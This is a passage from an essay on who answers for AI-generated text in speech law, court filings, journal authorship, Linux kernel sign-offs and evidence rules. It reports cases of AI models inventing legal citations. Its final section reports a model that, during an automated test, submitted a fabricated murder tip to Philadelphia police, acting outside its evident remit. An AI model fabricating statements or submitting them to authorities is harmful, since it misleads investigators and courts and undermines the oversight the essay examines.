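Several legal scholars go further and argue that the output isn't speech at all, for reasons that resemble the philosophical ones. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy point out that no human speaker knows what a model is saying as it says it. Peter Salib argues that the output is no one's protected speech, whether the model's, the developer's or the user's. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison think that leading models lack communicative intent. Even if they are right, the company can still be held to account, because it is responsible for a defective product whether or not the product speaks. Product liability treats a chatbot's dangerous reply much as it treats a faulty brake. A family harmed by the reply can recover damages, but nobody has to defend the reply or retract it, because this approach doesn't treat it as anyone's claim.

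A company might argue both that its chatbot's output is protected speech and that no reasonable reader would take it as fact. The two arguments are compatible, since both are true of satire. But they fit poorly with advertising the chatbot as a source of information.

Branum's own objection is practical. If the law protected machine text only when a person had adopted it as their own, officials would need to know who had adopted what. She imagines a campaign volunteer who tells an automated agent to promote a candidate and leaves it to write and post for weeks. Software can suggest that a model wrote a post, and a credential can show that a human controls the account, but neither shows that a particular person adopted the words. She fears that institutions would settle for checking that a real person is present. Many writers would then lose their anonymity, and officials still wouldn't know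 who had adopted any given text.

American law also has not settled who counts as the source of a chatbot's statements. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability as publishers of information that someone else provides. According to Branum, no court has decided whether chatbot output qualifies as such information. A company that relied on Section 230 would have to show that someone else provided the words, which is difficult when its own model generated them.

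### Lawyers who sign

One way to avoid these disputes is to make a named person vouch for the text before anyone relies on it. Lawyers in American federal courts vouch for every filing they sign. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the legal claims. The judge can impose sanctions if the certification is false.

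In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case about invented citations, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline, and its output included several court decisions that did not exist. He asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and the answer was yes. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without checking the cases. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the real judges falsely credited with the fake opinions.

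Judge Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. He objected to the lawyers standing by the invented decisions after the airline's lawyers could not find them and the court had asked for copies. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem promptly. Much of the penalty was therefore for failing to answer a challenge. Schwartz had also questioned whether the decisions were real, but he asked ChatGPT, which had no duty to the court and could not be fined for its answer.

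These sanctions have not stopped lawyers from filing citations invented by AI. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who keeps a public database of these incidents, had listed hundreds by the end of 2025. Invented citations are fairly likely to be caught because opposing lawyers have good reason to look up the cases cited against them, so a lawyer who thought a case was invented would have little to gain by citing it. Many of these lawyers probably overestimated the tool. Penalties do little to deter people who don't think they are taking a risk, although the publicity may make others aware of it.

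A person can also sign a document in good faith when it contains a mistake. The Decoder's *Anthropic is forced to apologize after Claude undercuts its legal team* describes a copyright suit in which music publishers accused Anthropic of infringement. Anthropic's lawyers gave Claude a link to a real statistics article and asked it to format the citation. Claude kept the link, journal and year but made up the title and authors. A manual check missed the error, and the citation went into an expert's testimony. Anthropic called this an honest mistake, because the article existed and supported the testimony, but its lawyer still had to apologise to the court. Although Anthropic had built the model and was the client, the court expected the lawyer, who was responsible for the filing, to answer for the error.

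### Authors and contributors

Scientific journals faced the question within weeks of ChatGPT's release. By January 2023, at least four papers and preprints had credited it as an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires an author to have contributed substantially, helped write or revise the paper, and approved the final version. An author must also agree to be accountable for the work, which includes making sure that someone investigates and resolves questions about its accuracy. In 2023 the committee added that journals should not list chatbots as authors, because chatbots cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work.

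The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors and publishers, took the same position in February 2023. It gave the further reason that AI tools are not legal entities, so they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licences. Human authors are fully responsible even for the parts that a tool produced. COPE's two reasons are separable, since legal status would let an entity such as the proposed A-corp sign a licence but would not enable it to explain a strange result in a table.

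Neither rule depends on how good the text is. A model that wrote better papers than its users would still be ineligible, because the editor needs someone who will reply when a reader finds an error two years later. Many journals make an exception for scientists who died before publication, listing them as authors even though they can't investigate errors. But those scientists took responsibility for their work while they were alive, and they usually have living coauthors who can answer for the paper. If a chatbot were the only author, the editor would have no one to contact about errors.

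The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has a more explicit rule. Since 2004, contributors have added a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to each change. The line certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. Under the kernel's guidance on AI coding assistants, AI agents must not add this line because only humans can legally certify the statement. The person who submits the code must review everything the AI wrote and take full responsibility for it. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the model.

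The "Assisted-by" and "Signed-off-by" lines separate attribution, in the loose sense, from accountability. A developer can use the first to see which model to suspect if similar bugs keep turning up, and the second to see whom to write to about a particular bug. Maintainers who pass a change along add their own sign-offs, so she usually has several people to ask. The certificate covers only the right to submit the code, not whether the code works, so the guidance adds a duty to review. A contributor could satisfy the certificate with code he doesn't understand, but he would have trouble answering a maintainer who asked why he had written it that way.

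All these rules depend on somebody being able to read the text before signing. A lawyer can look up twelve citations in an afternoon. If an agent produces more code in a night than its user can read in a month, the user can still sign for all of it, but the signature shows only that he accepts the blame.

### Why courts want speakers they can question

A railway could sue a taxi firm over a false story about the last train, and a witness might offer to testify that a ticket clerk told her it left at 23:10. If the railway offers the clerk's words to prove when the train left, an American court will generally exclude them as hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. The clerk was not under oath when he spoke, and the taxi firm's lawyer cannot cross-examine him to find out which train he meant and whether he saw it leave, remembers it correctly and is being honest.

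The hearsay rule casts doubt on Peirce's favourite example, the affidavit. Swearing a false affidavit carries penalties, but an affidavit would still usually count as hearsay at a trial, and the judge would want its author there in person. The law of evidence therefore requires something close to discursive responsibility as well as liability.

A commentary from Pace University discusses how the hearsay rule applies to a chatbot that tells a user the filing deadline for an injury claim. The Federal Rules of Evidence define the maker of a hearsay statement as a person, so courts have generally treated machine output, such as breathalyser readings and GPS records, as outside the rule. A court would therefore exclude a clerk's statement about the last train if nobody could question him, but that objection might not keep out the same statement from a chatbot.

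According to the commentary, AI systems cannot be cross-examined. A lawyer could type questions into a chatbot in the courtroom, but a new copy of the model would answer them without being under oath. The Hangman experiments suggest that this copy might invent an explanation of what the earlier one had meant. The court would learn more from its answers about how such models behave than about why the original statement appeared.

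Hearsay law sometimes accepts a statement from someone who isn't in court to explain it. According to the commentary, most of these exceptions depend on human psychology. For example, a person startled by an accident has little time to make something up, but this reasoning doesn't apply to a chatbot because it doesn't get startled. Business records are closer to machine output because the law relies on the reliability of the process that produces them. A court may admit them if an employee or other qualified witness confirms that the firm makes them routinely, so a person usually still describes the process in court.

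In US criminal cases, the accused has a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), prosecutors wanted to prove a driver's blood-alcohol level with a laboratory report. The analyst who had signed it was on leave, so they called a colleague who knew the laboratory's methods but had played no part in the test. New Mexico's highest court allowed this, reasoning that the analyst had merely copied down a number from a machine. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. The analyst had also certified that the sample arrived sealed and that he had followed the procedure, and the colleague couldn't answer for those statements because he hadn't made them.

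### Testing the machine instead

Machine output that amounts to an expert opinion is harder to accept on the same terms as a breathalyser reading. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to help the court, rest on sufficient facts and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. A party could avoid this scrutiny by presenting an AI system's analysis with no expert to explain it. Proposed Rule 707 (text in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*) would prevent this by applying the same requirements to the machine's output, with an exemption for "basic scientific instruments".

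This rule would apply the reliability view, since nobody would have to vouch for the output's truth. An overall error rate would not be enough, though, because the method has to be reliable for the facts of the case. If the dispute were about a night with engineering works, a judge would need the chatbot's error rate on such nights.

The proposal has stalled. Its drafters, the federal courts' Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, received more than 70 written comments, according to their *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that "machine-generated evidence", taken literally, could include a computer printout. As with the self-correcting thermometer, it is hard to say exactly where instruments end and something more like a witness begins. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that in June 2026 the committee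 that supervises the drafters sent the proposal back for revision and further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already said the proposal was more than three years from taking effect, and LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) said the drafters would consult technical experts at a small conference on 15 October.

For now, a party can authenticate machine output under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the process and showing that it produces an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the complaint that this rule confuses authenticity with accuracy. A printout may be an authentic record of what a chatbot wrote even if what the chatbot wrote is false.

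### A police tip that no human wrote

In all these cases, somebody had chosen to offer a chatbot to the public or submit its text to a court. But on 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police a claim about a murder. No human had asked for the claim or seen it before it was sent. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can submit tips.

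ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model wrote in the form that it might have information. It said it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street mentioned on the page, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that the page described no suspect and that the model left the name and contact fields blank. A detective following up the tip would have had no one to contact and no way to find out which description it meant.

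The tip never reached a detective. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found it in the website's records, marked as spam, only after Anthropic told them about it. Anthropic had discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent the tip, and notified the police nine days later. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the police, citing transparency and accountability, made the matter public just before Anthropic published its own account.

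Anthropic also explained that the model's instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. From the transcript, the company concluded that Claude seemed to be producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though it said that further analysis might change its view. If that is right, the model was doing something like filling in a specimen form, which is not asserting anything. But Davidson's point about actors and jokers applies, because the police could not have known from the words that they were only an example.

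The police said that their safeguards had limited the impact, but that this did not make it less serious for an AI system to present fabricated information as if it came from a person who knew about a homicide. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of the incidents it covers as minimal. Both assessments can be true, since the spam flag, rather than anything in the test, prevented harm.

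A person who sent the same tip could have committed a crime, because Pennsylvania law forbids people to pretend to give the police information about an offence when they know they have none. The offence requires knowledge, and no one at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it. The company could still answer for running the test carelessly, and in Bovens's terms it did give an account to a forum, which judged the account and criticised it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic stopped the testing process, added a further check for future tests, and met the police the day after notifying them. The company also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. These measures make a repeat less likely, but like the thermometer's recalibration, they are repairs and do not penalise the model.

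The whole process depended on Anthropic choosing to search its records and report what it found. Moffatt could show the tribunal what the chatbot had said and which company ran it, whereas the police had an anonymous form that looked like many others. If the sender had been an open model running on a private computer, the police might never have learned that a machine had written the form.

### Whom the injured party can question

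A ruling like Moffatt's might get the traveller her taxi fare without an explanation. A notice that a station manager had drafted with a model and signed would serve her better, because she could ask the manager to explain it. Courts, medical journals and the Linux kernel project all require a person to answer for text drafted with AI.

Evidence law requires less of machines than of people. Courts can admit a breathalyser reading without anyone promising that it is true, and Rule 707 would apply a stricter version of this approach to AI analysis. The resulting verdicts may well be accurate. But a defendant who lost because of a system's mistake could challenge only the system's test results and the party that relied on it, because no witness would have claimed that the answer was true.

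Some people may never learn of an AI's statements about them. Walters knew what ChatGPT had said about him because Riehl told him, but a landlord who reads something similar about an applicant may let the flat to someone else without telling her why. She couldn't then ask anyone to retract the statement, because she wouldn't know it existed.
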